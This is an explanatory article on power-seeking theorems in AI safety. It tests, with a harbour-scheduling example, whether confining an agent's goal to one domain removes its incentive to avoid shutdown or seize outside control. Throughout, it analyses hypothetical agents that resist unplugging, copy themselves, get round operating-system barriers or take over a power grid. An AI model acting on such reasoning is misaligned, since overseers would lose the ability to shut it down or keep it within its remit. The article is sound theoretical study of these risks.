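# Power-seeking theorems and AI agents whose goals are confined to a narrow domain

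## Power-seeking theorems and goals limited to one domain

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about artificial agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach a goal. They show that in certain environments, for most goals an agent could have, its best strategy is to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). AI safety researchers are interested in these theorems because an agent that resists shutdown and gathers control could gain power over people that nobody meant to give it.

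Many AI systems, however, have tasks confined to one domain, meaning one bounded part of the world. It is not obvious whether the theorems still apply to agents with such narrow goals. A program that schedules ships in one harbour seems to have nothing to gain from running a power station, but the informal argument behind the theorems has included narrow goals from the start.

### The informal argument

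The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless the designers counteract it.

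Omohundro's stock example was a chess-playing robot, which has a very narrow goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, predicted that such a robot, if powerful enough and not very carefully designed, would resist unplugging, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It would resist unplugging because it can't play chess while switched off, not because it fears death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this logic, while some very smart adults kept arguing against it.

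The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that attaining them raises the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill out a tax return, for example, but in modern societies people with very different aims have a reason to do it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that much of Bostrom's list fits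 under the heading of power, since an agent that still exists has at least some power to pursue its goals, and resources and information add to that power.

Bostrom also considered a superintelligence whose final goal concerns only one small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argued that it would still have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to compute better arrangements inside the volume and to build defences around it. He had in mind an agent without serious rivals, with technology so mature that one self-reproducing probe could start the whole expansion. He allowed that agents without such technology, or with competitors of similar strength, may often find that acquiring more resources is not worthwhile. A harbour scheduler is far from the position he described, so the passage supports fewer conclusions about it than a quick reading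 suggests.

### Why theorists wanted a proof

The phrase "a wide range of final goals" does not specify how wide the range is or which goals fall outside it. Turner and colleagues describe a dispute that this vagueness allowed. Some researchers speculated that intelligent agents would have an incentive to seek resources and power, and others replied that the worry came from reading human instincts into machines. A proof can avoid the dispute about instincts because it requires only a description of an environment and a collection of goals. One can then ask for how many of those goals a given action is the best one.

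The later proofs have not ended the dispute. Tarsney thinks there is something right in the idea, but that no one has yet formalised it in a satisfactory general way, because the theorems assume agents that maximise a particular kind of sum of rewards and build a good deal of structure into the situations those agents face. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical and argues that neither the informal defences nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI.

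### The harbour as a decision problem

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. An MDP consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, and we can define all three for the harbour.

Suppose an agent schedules ships in a harbour with three berths, and the harbour is its whole domain. The surrounding region has a power grid, a budget office and other ports. A *state* is a complete description of the harbour and the region at one moment. If each berth is either free or occupied, the harbour has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible conditions. The region also has 8 if the grid is either normal or short of power, the budget office is either willing or unwilling to pay for more staff, and the nearest other port is either open or closed. Together they make 8 × 8 = 64 states. A real harbour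 would need far more, but the logic would be the same. The *outside state* is the condition of everything outside the domain.

An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as sending the waiting ship to berth 2, holding it at anchor, or telephoning the budget office. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. For example, sending a ship to berth 2 might fill the berth with probability 0.95 and fail because of fog with probability 0.05. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the harbour reached that state.

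A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and in this theory it stands for the agent's goal. For the small harbour it is a list of 64 numbers. A port authority might choose a list that gives one point for each occupied berth. The theory equally allows a list that gives points for blackouts, or one that nobody could explain.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an *optimal policy* for a reward function obtains the highest possible expected total reward. At least one optimal policy always exists in a finite model of this kind. The theorems are about optimal policies, so they describe what would serve a goal best, and a trained system can behave very differently.

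Future rewards usually count for less in this total. With a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is.

A simpler example, without the 64 states, shows how the discount factor γ affects a decision. Each step is a day, and the reward is the number of ships the harbour loads that day, currently two. The agent can close the harbour today to repair a crane, after which the harbour will load three ships a day. The repair loses 2 ships today and gains 1 on every later day. The discounted value of those gains is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 this is 1, so the optimal policy skips the repair. At γ = 0.9 it is 9, more than four times the loss. Repair is optimal whenever γ is above 2/3. The reward depends only on ships loaded, so the agent repairs the crane only as a means to load more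 ships later. This is a minimal case of instrumental reasoning, and so far it involves only actions inside the harbour.

### Four meanings of "narrow"

People who call an AI system narrow may mean that its goal, its permissions, its abilities or the duration of its task is limited. In everyday cases these limits tend to occur together. A human harbour master, for example, has a goal about the harbour, authority over the harbour, few means of influencing much else, and a shift that ends. An artificial agent can have some of these limits without the others, and much of the confusion about confined goals comes from mistaking one kind of limit for another.

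A limit on *content* restricts what the goal is about. The harbour agent has such a limit if its reward function gives the same number to any two states that differ only outside the harbour. A blackout in the next town then doesn't change its reward. The limit applies only to the reward function, so the same agent may still have the passwords to the grid's control room, have permission to use them, and run for decades.

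An agent's permissions are what its operators allow it to do, and they can be narrow even when its goal is broad. Suppose the port authority forbids the agent to contact the budget office but gives it a reward function that tracks the prosperity of the whole region. In his talk, Omohundro imagined designers who put operating-system barriers around a system's code so that it could not rewrite itself. He predicted that an intelligent system would treat the barriers as problems to solve if a rewrite would serve its goal. That prediction may not hold generally, but the barriers leave the system's goal unchanged either way.

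Much of the resistance to the chess example is based on limits on *ability*. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University project's blog, disputes Omohundro's argument, which it reads as a claim about the kinds of AI system that already exist. An ordinary chess program seems unlikely to resist being unplugged, because it only searches through legal moves, and no legal move reaches a power switch. (One could add that its goal concerns positions on an abstract board rather than any physical place, which would be a stricter limit on content than the harbour agent has.) Omohundro's robot, by contrast, can model the effects of its actions on the world, including on itself. Both systems can be described as wanting to win at chess, but that description leaves out this difference, which decides the case. In the harbour, an agent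 might have a goal about air pollution across the region but only be able to output a berth number from 1 to 3. Its goal would be wide in content, but it would have no means of telephoning anyone.

How long the agent has to act also matters. If it has a fixed-length contract and no discounting, repairing the crane loses two ships on the first day and gains one on each remaining day. The repair only breaks even over a three-day contract, but over a week it gains six ships for the two lost. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation likewise starts from a goal that extends some way into the future, and survival can contribute less to that goal as its end approaches. An agent with a region-wide goal, every permission and great ability might still have only an afternoon to act.

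A task that can be completed does not necessarily limit how long an agent works on it. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and keep acquiring resources for further tests, as long as the effort had no relevant downside and no other action had higher expected utility. Similarly, an agent told to berth the three ships now at anchor could finish by noon and spend the rest of the year checking that they were berthed.

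In an MDP, the reward function represents content, the actions and transition probabilities represent ability, and the discount rate or a fixed last step represents duration. The plain model has no separate element for permission. A modeller can represent the ban on calls to the budget office in two ways, though neither quite matches a rule in practice. Deleting the call from the list of actions turns the ban into a limit on ability, whereas an agent under a real rule could still make the call. Adding a penalty for the call means that the reward function is no longer about the harbour alone.

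### The question about confined goals

We can isolate the effect of limiting a goal's content from the other three limits by imagining a harbour agent with wide permissions, wide abilities and no end date, whose reward function depends only on the harbour. Does this limit on content remove the agent's reason to gain control elsewhere? The agent has a reason to gain control over the grid, the budget office or the other ports if doing so is part of an optimal policy for its reward function and leaving them alone would earn it less reward.

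An agent can have reason to act outside the harbour even though no change there earns it anything in itself. Suppose it gives up loading two ships today to press the budget office for a second tug crew, and from tomorrow the harbour loads three a day. The arithmetic is the same as in the crane example, so above γ = 2/3 the optimal policy is to call the office. This assumes that the office's decision affects the harbour. If the harbour will have the same tug crews whatever the office decides, the agent loses two ships and gains nothing by calling, whatever the value of γ. The answer therefore depends on *coupling*, a causal influence of the outside state on what happens in the domain or on how anyone measures it.

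It also depends on which goals one counts, because "most goals" means most of some set of goals. For the small harbour, that set could contain every possible list of 64 numbers, including lists that reward blackouts and closed ports. Or it could contain only the lists that ignore the outside state, each of which is determined by 8 numbers. An action that is best for most lists in the larger set need not be best for most lists in the smaller one.

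## How the counting argument for keeping options open works

A claim about "most goals" seems to require a view on how likely each goal is, which is open to dispute. Turner and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by comparing each reward function only with its own rearrangements, in which the same numbers go to different states. They then count how many of the rearrangements make a given action optimal. A small example from their paper shows how this works.

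### Options as patterns of visits

The example begins at a fork with three branches. In the paper it is an abstract diagram, but we can picture the states as rooms. One branch leads to a *terminal state*, which the agent can never leave. The left branch leads through a hallway to two rooms, L1 and L2, and the right branch leads through another hallway to R1 and R2. The agent can walk back and forth between the rooms in each pair. It can stay in L1, R1 or R2 for as long as it likes, but from L2 it has to return to L1 at the next step. No branch leads back to the fork.

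In the theory, an option is a whole future course rather than a single state. Each policy has a *visit distribution*, which lists how much time an agent following the policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. A state's entry is the sum over all steps t of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in that state at step t, where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent is in R1. If it stays there forever, the entries are 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 for R1 and 0 for R2. If it moves to R2 and stays, they are 1 and 1. If it alternates between the rooms, they are 4/3 and 2/3. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here. The value of a policy is the sum of each state's entry times its reward. With a reward of 0.3 in R1 and 0.9 in R2, the value is 0.6 for staying, 1.2 for moving and 1.0 for alternating.

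Turner and colleagues call an option *non-dominated* if it is strictly better than every alternative for at least one reward function and discount rate, and *dominated* otherwise. Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated because its list is a weighted average of the lists for staying and for moving, so its value can't exceed the higher of their two values. Alternating between L1 and L2 is non-dominated because the agent can't stay in L2 and has no better way to collect a high reward there.

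The agent in R1 seems better placed than the agent in L1 because it can settle in either room of its pair. Simply counting non-dominated options does not show this difference, since L1 and R1 each have two.

### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues adopt a philosophical view on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The best total reward obtainable from a state shows how well an agent starting there could achieve one goal. Averaging this over many goals gives a measure of the state, which they write in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

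POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the discounted total reward of an optimal policy that starts in state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remaining total into a reward per step. Without this factor, the measure would generally grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Thorstad calls the framework the Orbital Markov Model and builds up to the same formula from the simpler idea that a state's power is the value of the best policy from that state.

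Now let the reward of every state be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in the terminal state receives that state's reward at every future step, so the state's POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent in R1 can receive the higher of two rewards at every future step, so the POWER of R1 is the expected maximum of two draws, 2/3. For L1 the formula gives (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 for a very impatient agent to 7/12, about 0.58, for a very patient one. L1 has lower POWER than R1 because when L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only at every other step.

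POWER differs from a count of reachable states. An older measure called *empowerment* is closer to one. In a deterministic world with discrete states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach n steps ahead. This requires choosing n, and Turner and colleagues give an environment in which the result keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even. POWER uses the discount rate instead of a fixed n, and it accounts for how long the agent can remain in a good state.

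Which state has more POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal rewarded being in the terminal state, the terminal state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that R1 has more POWER than the terminal state without choosing a single distribution.

### Rearrangements and the meaning of "most"

A *permutation* of a reward function keeps the same numbers but changes which states they belong to. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. If three states have the rewards 1, 2 and 3, the orbit has six members. For the small harbour with 64 states and 64 different rewards, the orbit has 64 × 63 × 62 × … × 1 members, or about 10⁸⁹.

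Suppose an agent must settle forever in one of three states. Going right lets it choose between R1 and R2, and otherwise it ends up in the terminal state. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to these states in some order. The 3 falls on the terminal state in two of the six possible orders and on R1 or R2 in the other four, so going right is best for most of the orbit, which is the set of all six orders. The same holds for any three different numbers. The argument works without any assumption about how common each number is among real goals.

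The formal definition of "most" is weaker than the everyday meaning because it allows ties. One action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if in *every* orbit at least as many members strictly favour it as strictly favour the other. A reward function that gives every state the same number is the only member of its orbit and favours neither action, so that orbit is tied at zero. Some of the theorems add that the orbits cannot all be tied, which guarantees a strict inequality in some orbits but not in all.

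The paper states its results for distributions over reward functions and permutes those distributions too. A single reward function is a special case, so the results don't require uncertainty about the agent's goal. The count weights every member of an orbit equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

Each comparison also covers only two states. The terminal state has less POWER than L1 for most distributions, and L1 has less than R1 for most distributions. It doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three states in that order, because the two majorities may contain different distributions.

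### Why the larger set of options wins

One set of options *contains a copy of* another if we can relabel the states so that every option in the smaller set becomes an option in the larger one. Doing the relabelling twice must restore the original labels. In the example, we swap L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. Staying in L1 becomes staying in R1, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right. The agent in R1 can do both, and it can also move to R2 and stay there, which has no counterpart on the left.

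The proof matches each reward function that favours the smaller set, on the left, with one that favours the larger set, on the right. If the best option on the left is worth 10 and the best on the right is worth 7, for example, the proof gets the matching function by swapping the rewards of the left states with those of their partners on the right.

The swap moves the rewards along with the labels, so the right side's copy of the option that was worth 10 is now worth 10, and the best option on the right is worth at least that much. Each option on the left now has the value that its copy on the right had before the swap, which was at most 7. The rearranged reward function therefore favours the right.

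Two different reward functions never have the same partner, because undoing the swap recovers the original. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour the right as favour the left. The proof assumes nothing about which reward functions are likely.

The swap doesn't turn every reward function that favours the right into one that favours the left, since some favour the right both before and after it. Let R2 have reward 1, L2 have 0.9 and the other rooms have 0. A patient agent can get an average of 1 per step on the right by staying in R2, but only 0.45 on the left, because it can be in L2 only half the time. After the swap it can get 0.9 on the right and 0.5 on the left. Because of cases like this, more reward functions favour the right than the left.

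### From options to actions

Proposition 6.9 turns the matching into a result about choices. Suppose an agent in state s can take action a or action b. Consider all the visit distributions available to policies that take a in s, and all those available to policies that take b. The proposition applies if the set for a contains a copy of the set for b, and it has two parts with separate conditions:

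- If the agent can never return to s after taking b, then a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most distributions of reward functions.
- If a and b, or actions with identical effects, are the only ways to get from s to the states that follow them, then a is optimal for most reward functions compared with b.

Both parts hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. In the example, going right therefore tends to give the agent more POWER than going left, and tends to be optimal. If a also gives the agent a non-dominated option outside the copy, the tendency is strict rather than a tie.

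To cover every discount rate, the proposition requires a very exact match, in which the copy reproduces the whole journey, including its timing. If the hallway on the right were one step longer than the hallway on the left, the proposition would no longer apply, although the rooms at the end would be just as good. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries it needs as hard to satisfy.

Theorem 6.13 concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount rate of 1. This average depends only on the agent's *recurrent state distribution*, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, so states it visits only along the way don't matter. From the fork, there are five non-dominated distributions. In the long run, the agent can spend all its time in L1, in R1, in R2 or in the terminal state, or it can split its time equally between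 L1 and L2.

Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns available from the same state. The theorem requires that D contain a copy of D′, and that no state in these patterns appear in any other non-dominated pattern available to the agent. If both conditions hold, then for most reward functions an optimal policy ends up in D at least as readily as in D′. As before, if D also has a non-dominated pattern outside the copy, the two sets cannot tie in every orbit.

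The theorem doesn't specify how large the tendency is, but we can calculate it for the example. If the rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that maximises average reward does best by going right in about 47% of cases, going left in 29% and entering the terminal state in 24%. With γ at 0, only the next state's reward matters, so each branch is optimal in a third of cases. Patience therefore makes the terminal state optimal less often here, though it is still optimal for almost a quarter of the goals.

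Corollary 6.14 is the simplest of the broader results. It applies when an agent can reach, with certainty, at least two states in which it could remain for ever. For most reward functions, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in any given one of these states, and more likely if there is a third such state. If there are 100 such states, nothing else is available in the long run, and the rewards are independent and uniform, any given state is the best one for only 1% of reward functions.

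### How shutdown avoidance follows

The corollary concerns where an agent ends up, and it normally doesn't determine the route the agent takes to get there. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that optimal robots tend not to stay there, but they may still pass through.

An agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so an optimal policy that ends anywhere else must avoid that state completely. If the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, and the agent can reach other states in which to remain, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The proof doesn't depend on any reward for survival itself.

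The Pac-Man example applies this argument to a video game in which ghosts kill the player. The game then enters a "game over" state that shows the final position of everything on the screen. Suppose going left means immediate death and going right does not. By staying alive for now, the player can reach thousands of other long-run patterns, so going right is average-optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. However, some of those patterns are different "game over" screens, so the result supports avoiding this particular death but not a general preference for staying alive.

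Whether a real shutdown is a terminal state depends on the modeller. If the port authority turns off its scheduling agent, the staff will presumably run the harbour by hand and ships will keep arriving, so the single frozen state in the corollary is a poor description. Theorem 6.13 may still apply if the agent, while running, could operate the harbour exactly as the staff would and in other ways too. The patterns available to the running agent then contain a copy of the pattern that follows shutdown. But the swap that produces this copy exchanges states in which the agent is on with states in which it is off, and it affects only reward functions that assign those states different rewards.

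### What the environment has to be like

All of these results assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can observe its state completely, and that the agent acts optimally. Suboptimal agents need a separate theory. Assuming optimality can also make POWER overstate what an agent is able to do. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which the reader picks a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

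Reward must also depend only on the state. The harbour agent can have a goal about which berths are full, but a goal about how they were filled fits only if the state includes a record of the history. The broader results require a discount rate of exactly 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that strictly increases POWER at 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. The paper leaves to future work whether the results about *optimal* actions extend to rates near 1.

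Symmetry is the hardest assumption to check, because telling whether an environment qualifies requires most of the 22 numbered definitions in the paper's main text. The closest thing to a short test is to look for a fork where the long-run patterns available on one side share no states with those on the other, and one side contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Critics of the theorems have replied that ordinary environments often fail the conditions.

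Cycles are one case where the theorem can fail to apply. An agent repeating a three-state cycle spends a third of its time in each state, while one repeating a two-state cycle spends half its time in each, so relabelling the states can't turn one pattern into the other. If one action leads to a single three-state cycle and another leads to ten different two-state cycles, the second action's options contain no copy of the first's, and the theorem doesn't apply even though the second action clearly offers more options. Cycles that pass through a shared state can also be a problem, because the theorem doesn't allow the patterns being compared to share states with the other non-dominated patterns.

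Many actions are also reversible. The harbour agent can send a ship to berth 2 and move it to berth 3 an hour later. If two states can reach each other in one step and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent therefore gains almost no POWER by preferring one of them. If the agent could reach every state from every other with certainty, the same long-run patterns would be available after any action, and it would have no reason under Theorem 6.13 to choose one first action over another.

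Even when moves can't be reversed, the optimal action can be one that gives up options. Suppose a ship is in a one-way canal with four moorings, where it can stay at any mooring or go on to the next, and the fourth is a scrapyard. Under uniform rewards, the POWER of the moorings falls from 4/5 to 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 as the ship advances. But the first mooring is the best place to stay for only a quarter of reward functions, so a patient ship's optimal policy is usually to leave, which gives up POWER. The scrapyard is also the best final place for only a quarter, so the ship usually avoids ending there, and the corollary holds. However, a prediction that the ship will always take the action that preserves the most options would usually be wrong about its first move.

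A similar confusion affects the paper's example of a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because an intact vase can still be broken later. But this doesn't mean most optimal policies preserve it for good. If the agent can move around equally well whether the vase is intact or broken, swapping the rewards of the "intact" and "broken" states turns each goal that favours an intact vase in the long run into one that favours a broken vase, so neither kind of goal has a majority.

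Irregular randomness is probably the most serious limit. Suppose a docking manoeuvre fails with probability 0.05 on one branch, and every manoeuvre on the other branch fails with probability 0.06. These probabilities enter the visit distributions, and relabelling states can't change 0.05 into 0.06. Pac-Man has this problem if one ghost always moves at random. A living player then can't be certain of reaching any particular final screen, so Corollary 6.14 no longer covers the choice between going left and right. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and hope for a theory of "almost similar" sets.

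A small irregularity, such as 0.06 in place of 0.05, changes the value of each policy only slightly, so the share of uniformly drawn goals that favour each action should also change only slightly. The theorems give sufficient conditions, so an environment that fails them can still have the tendency.

More randomness can remove the tendency altogether. Suppose that avoiding shutdown sends the agent at random to one of 100 permanent states, each equally likely. Its expected reward is the average of those states' rewards. If all rewards are independent and uniform, the shutdown state's reward exceeds that average exactly half the time, so neither choice has an advantage. If the agent could choose among the 100 states, shutdown would be best for only 1 reward function in 101. The agent can reach the same states in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether it can choose among them.

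### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post that corrects its author's reading of an early version of the theorem, shows this with an example about careers. A student can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to a trade school that leads to a third. The trade school also leaves college open for later, so it gives the student access to all three careers, and more power than college does.

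But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, one of the two college careers is best two times out of three. The student then does best to go straight to college, because the trade school would only cause delay. The post concludes that states with high power are sometimes "just too out-of-the-way", and that where optimal agents tend to go depends on where they start.

The 2021 paper proves the point in an appendix with an environment of the same kind. The action that seeks more POWER leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3. The other action leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER is an average over goals, so a third possibility raises it even if most goals have no use for that possibility. Whether an action is optimal for most goals depends on how many goals it is best for, not on how much better it is.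 The two measures agree at the kind of fork described above, where the futures on either side are separate, but they can disagree when the futures overlap, as they do for the trade school and the college, which share two of their careers.

The theorems are therefore narrower than some of the conclusions people draw from them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say that they lack a formal understanding of when seeking POWER disempowers others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction needs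 a model of the world in which takeover has the structure the theorems require, and neither work provides one.

The argument also needs the set of possible goals to be closed under the relevant rearrangements, meaning that if one reward function is a possible goal, the version with the rewards swapped is too. Turner and colleagues note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an arbitrary member of its orbit (the set of its rearranged versions) may be a poor guide to what they choose. The orbit of a harbour goal includes some strange ones. One permutation takes the reward for three full berths and gives it to an empty harbour during a blackout. Another exchanges the rewards of two states that have the same ships in the same berths and differ only in whether the nearest other port is open.

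## What changes when reward depends only on the agent's own domain

If the agent's goal concerns only the harbour, those last two states already have the same reward, so swapping their rewards changes nothing. Most other permutations turn the goal into one that is partly about the region. The theorems' count includes all of these altered goals, which can make up most of the majority.

We can write every state as a pair (d, o), where d is the condition of the domain and o is the outside state. A reward function R is *domain-only* if there is a function r such that R(d, o) = r(d) for every d and o. In the small harbour, r is a list of 8 numbers, and R repeats each one for all 8 conditions of the region.

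### Merging states that the goal does not distinguish

For a domain-only reward we can take an option's visit distribution f and add up the entries that differ only outside the domain:

g(d) = Σₒ f(d, o)

The result g is the *projection* of f onto the domain. It gives the time the harbour spends in each of its 8 conditions, whatever happens in the region. Every (d, o) with the same d has the same reward r(d), so the option's value is Σ g(d) r(d). Two options with the same projection therefore have the same value for every domain-only reward.

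For example, at a discount factor of 0.5 the entries add up to 2. Suppose one policy keeps all three berths full forever under a normal grid, so its entry for that state is 2. Another also keeps them full, but the grid runs short of power from the third step onwards, so it has an entry of 1.5 for full berths under a normal grid and 0.5 for full berths during the shortage. Both policies project to an entry of 2 for "three berths full", so no goal about the harbour alone can make one better than the other.

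The merging applies to the goal, not the environment. A harbour with three full berths gets the same reward today whether or not the grid is short of power, but a shortage may stop the cranes tomorrow. We therefore have to work out the options in the full model, including the region, before projecting them. If the outside state never affects what happens in the harbour, we can leave the region out of the model from the start without changing the best obtainable value of any harbour goal.

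### POWER over the harbour

POWER is an average over reward functions, and Turner and colleagues define it for any distribution of bounded rewards. We can therefore choose a distribution that contains only domain-only rewards. The formula becomes

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[max Σ g(d) r(d) − r(dₛ)]

where the maximum is over the projections of the options available from s, dₛ is the condition of the domain in s, and E is the average over r. Only the projections appear in it, so a state has high POWER in this sense if the agent can bring about many different conditions of the harbour from there. Being able to change the region contributes nothing by itself.

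Making reward depend only on the agent's own domain can reverse which of two states has more POWER. Suppose the agent's domain is a harbour. From state X, the agent can bring the region to any of ten end conditions, but a damaged lock gate leaves only one possible condition for the harbour. From state Y, it can bring the harbour to any of three end conditions but can't change the region. Assume that the agent reaches its chosen end state in one step and that all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the expected maximum of n rewards is n/(n + 1). If every end state has its own reward, X has a POWER of 10/11 and Y has 3/4. If reward depends only on the harbour, X has 1/2 and Y still has 3/4.

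Power can be viewed as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If that range includes only goals about a harbour, the power in question is power over the harbour, roughly the kind a harbour master has more of than a finance minister. A result about POWER averaged over harbour goals is therefore not a result about control in general, even though the formula and the name are the same.

### Counting goals in the harbour

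A small example shows how the counts change. The example and its arithmetic are illustrative and do not come from the published papers.

Suppose the agent must permanently set the harbour's timetable to either morning or evening. It can stay within its remit and leave the regional grid to the grid's operators, or it can expand by taking over the grid and also settling on one of three ways to share electricity among the towns. The harbour gets the same electricity in every case. Staying offers 2 end states, one for each timetable with the grid as it is. Expanding offers 2 × 3 = 6, one for each combination of timetable and sharing arrangement.

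If the reward is unrestricted and gives each of the 8 end states a different number, expanding is optimal whenever the highest number falls on one of the 6 end states that require it. This happens for three quarters of the orbit, or 30,240 of its 40,320 members, and staying is optimal for the other 10,080. The 6 end states that require expansion contain three separate copies of the 2 that don't, one for each way of sharing electricity. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general rule in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, then under suitable conditions at least n times as many members of each orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller. With 1,000 ways of sharing electricity, the ratio in the harbour would be 1,000 to 1.

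When the reward depends only on the timetable, staying and expanding let the agent get the same maximum reward. If the morning timetable has the higher reward, the agent can get it with either action, and the same is true of the evening timetable. This holds for every domain-only reward, whether there are 3 ways of sharing electricity or 1,000. The size of the outside world, which determined how large the majority was before, no longer affects the comparison.

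### Indifference and small costs

Whether an indifferent agent stays within its remit depends on how it breaks ties. Turner and Tadepalli also consider an agent that picks uniformly at random among its best outcomes. If the morning timetable is best, the harbour agent has four best end states, and three of them require it to take over the grid, so it would expand with probability 3/4. If it instead chose at random between its two first actions, it would expand with probability 1/2.

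An agent that discounts the future will prefer not to take over the grid if doing so reduces the harbour's earnings. Suppose that the takeover delays the new timetable by one day, during which the harbour earns nothing. The preferred timetable earns 1 a day. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and expanding is worth 8.1. Staying is strictly better at every discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward would still be indifferent, because one lost day has no effect on that average. It would prefer to stay only if the loss recurred, for instance if a berth were permanently used to store grid equipment.

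The reward lost by expanding also gives some protection when a goal is not quite domain-only. Suppose the port authority means to write a harbour goal, but one way of sharing electricity accidentally earns an extra ε a day. Expanding is then worth 8.1 × (1 + ε), which exceeds 9 once ε is above about 0.11. In general the threshold is (1 − γ)/γ. At a discount factor of 0.99 it is only about 0.0101, so an extra reward slightly above one per cent of the harbour's daily reward would make the takeover optimal. A patient agent's goal therefore needs to be confined to its domain more exactly than an impatient agent's, at least where expanding loses reward once and the extra reward continues forever.

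### Why the theorem is still true

The theorem for unrestricted rewards also covers individual reward functions, including domain-only ones. It may therefore seem odd that the theorem can give a result in favour of expansion when no harbour goal favours expanding.

A reward function that gives 1 for the morning timetable and 0 for the evening timetable assigns 1 to four of the 8 end states and 0 to the other four. There are 70 ways to distribute these values over the end states, so the orbit has 70 members. Expanding always gives access to at least one end state with value 1, because there are four of them and staying gives access to only two end states. In 15 members, both of the end states available by staying have value 0, so expanding is strictly better. In the other 55 the two actions tie, so no member strictly favours staying.

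The theorem requires at least as many members to favour expanding as staying, and here 15 favour expanding and none favour staying. But only 2 of the 70 members are domain-only, and both are among the 55 ties. One gives a reward of 1 to the morning timetable in all four conditions of the grid, and the other does the same for the evening timetable. The 15 members that favour expanding all give no reward for either timetable as long as the operators run the grid. Such a goal depends on who controls the grid, so an agent whose goal concerns only the harbour could not have it.

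| Goals counted | Favour expanding | Favour staying | Tie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 different rewards, all 40,320 arrangements | 30,240 | 10,080 | 0 |
| Four 1s and four 0s, all 70 arrangements | 15 | 0 | 55 |
| The 2 domain-only arrangements | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The 70 arrangements, with a day's delay and γ = 0.9 | 15 | 55 | 0 |
| The 2 domain-only arrangements, with the same delay | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the reward on the lost day stays at 0. These rows don't contradict the theorems, because the results that cover every discount factor require the options to match in timing, and the delay makes their timing differ.

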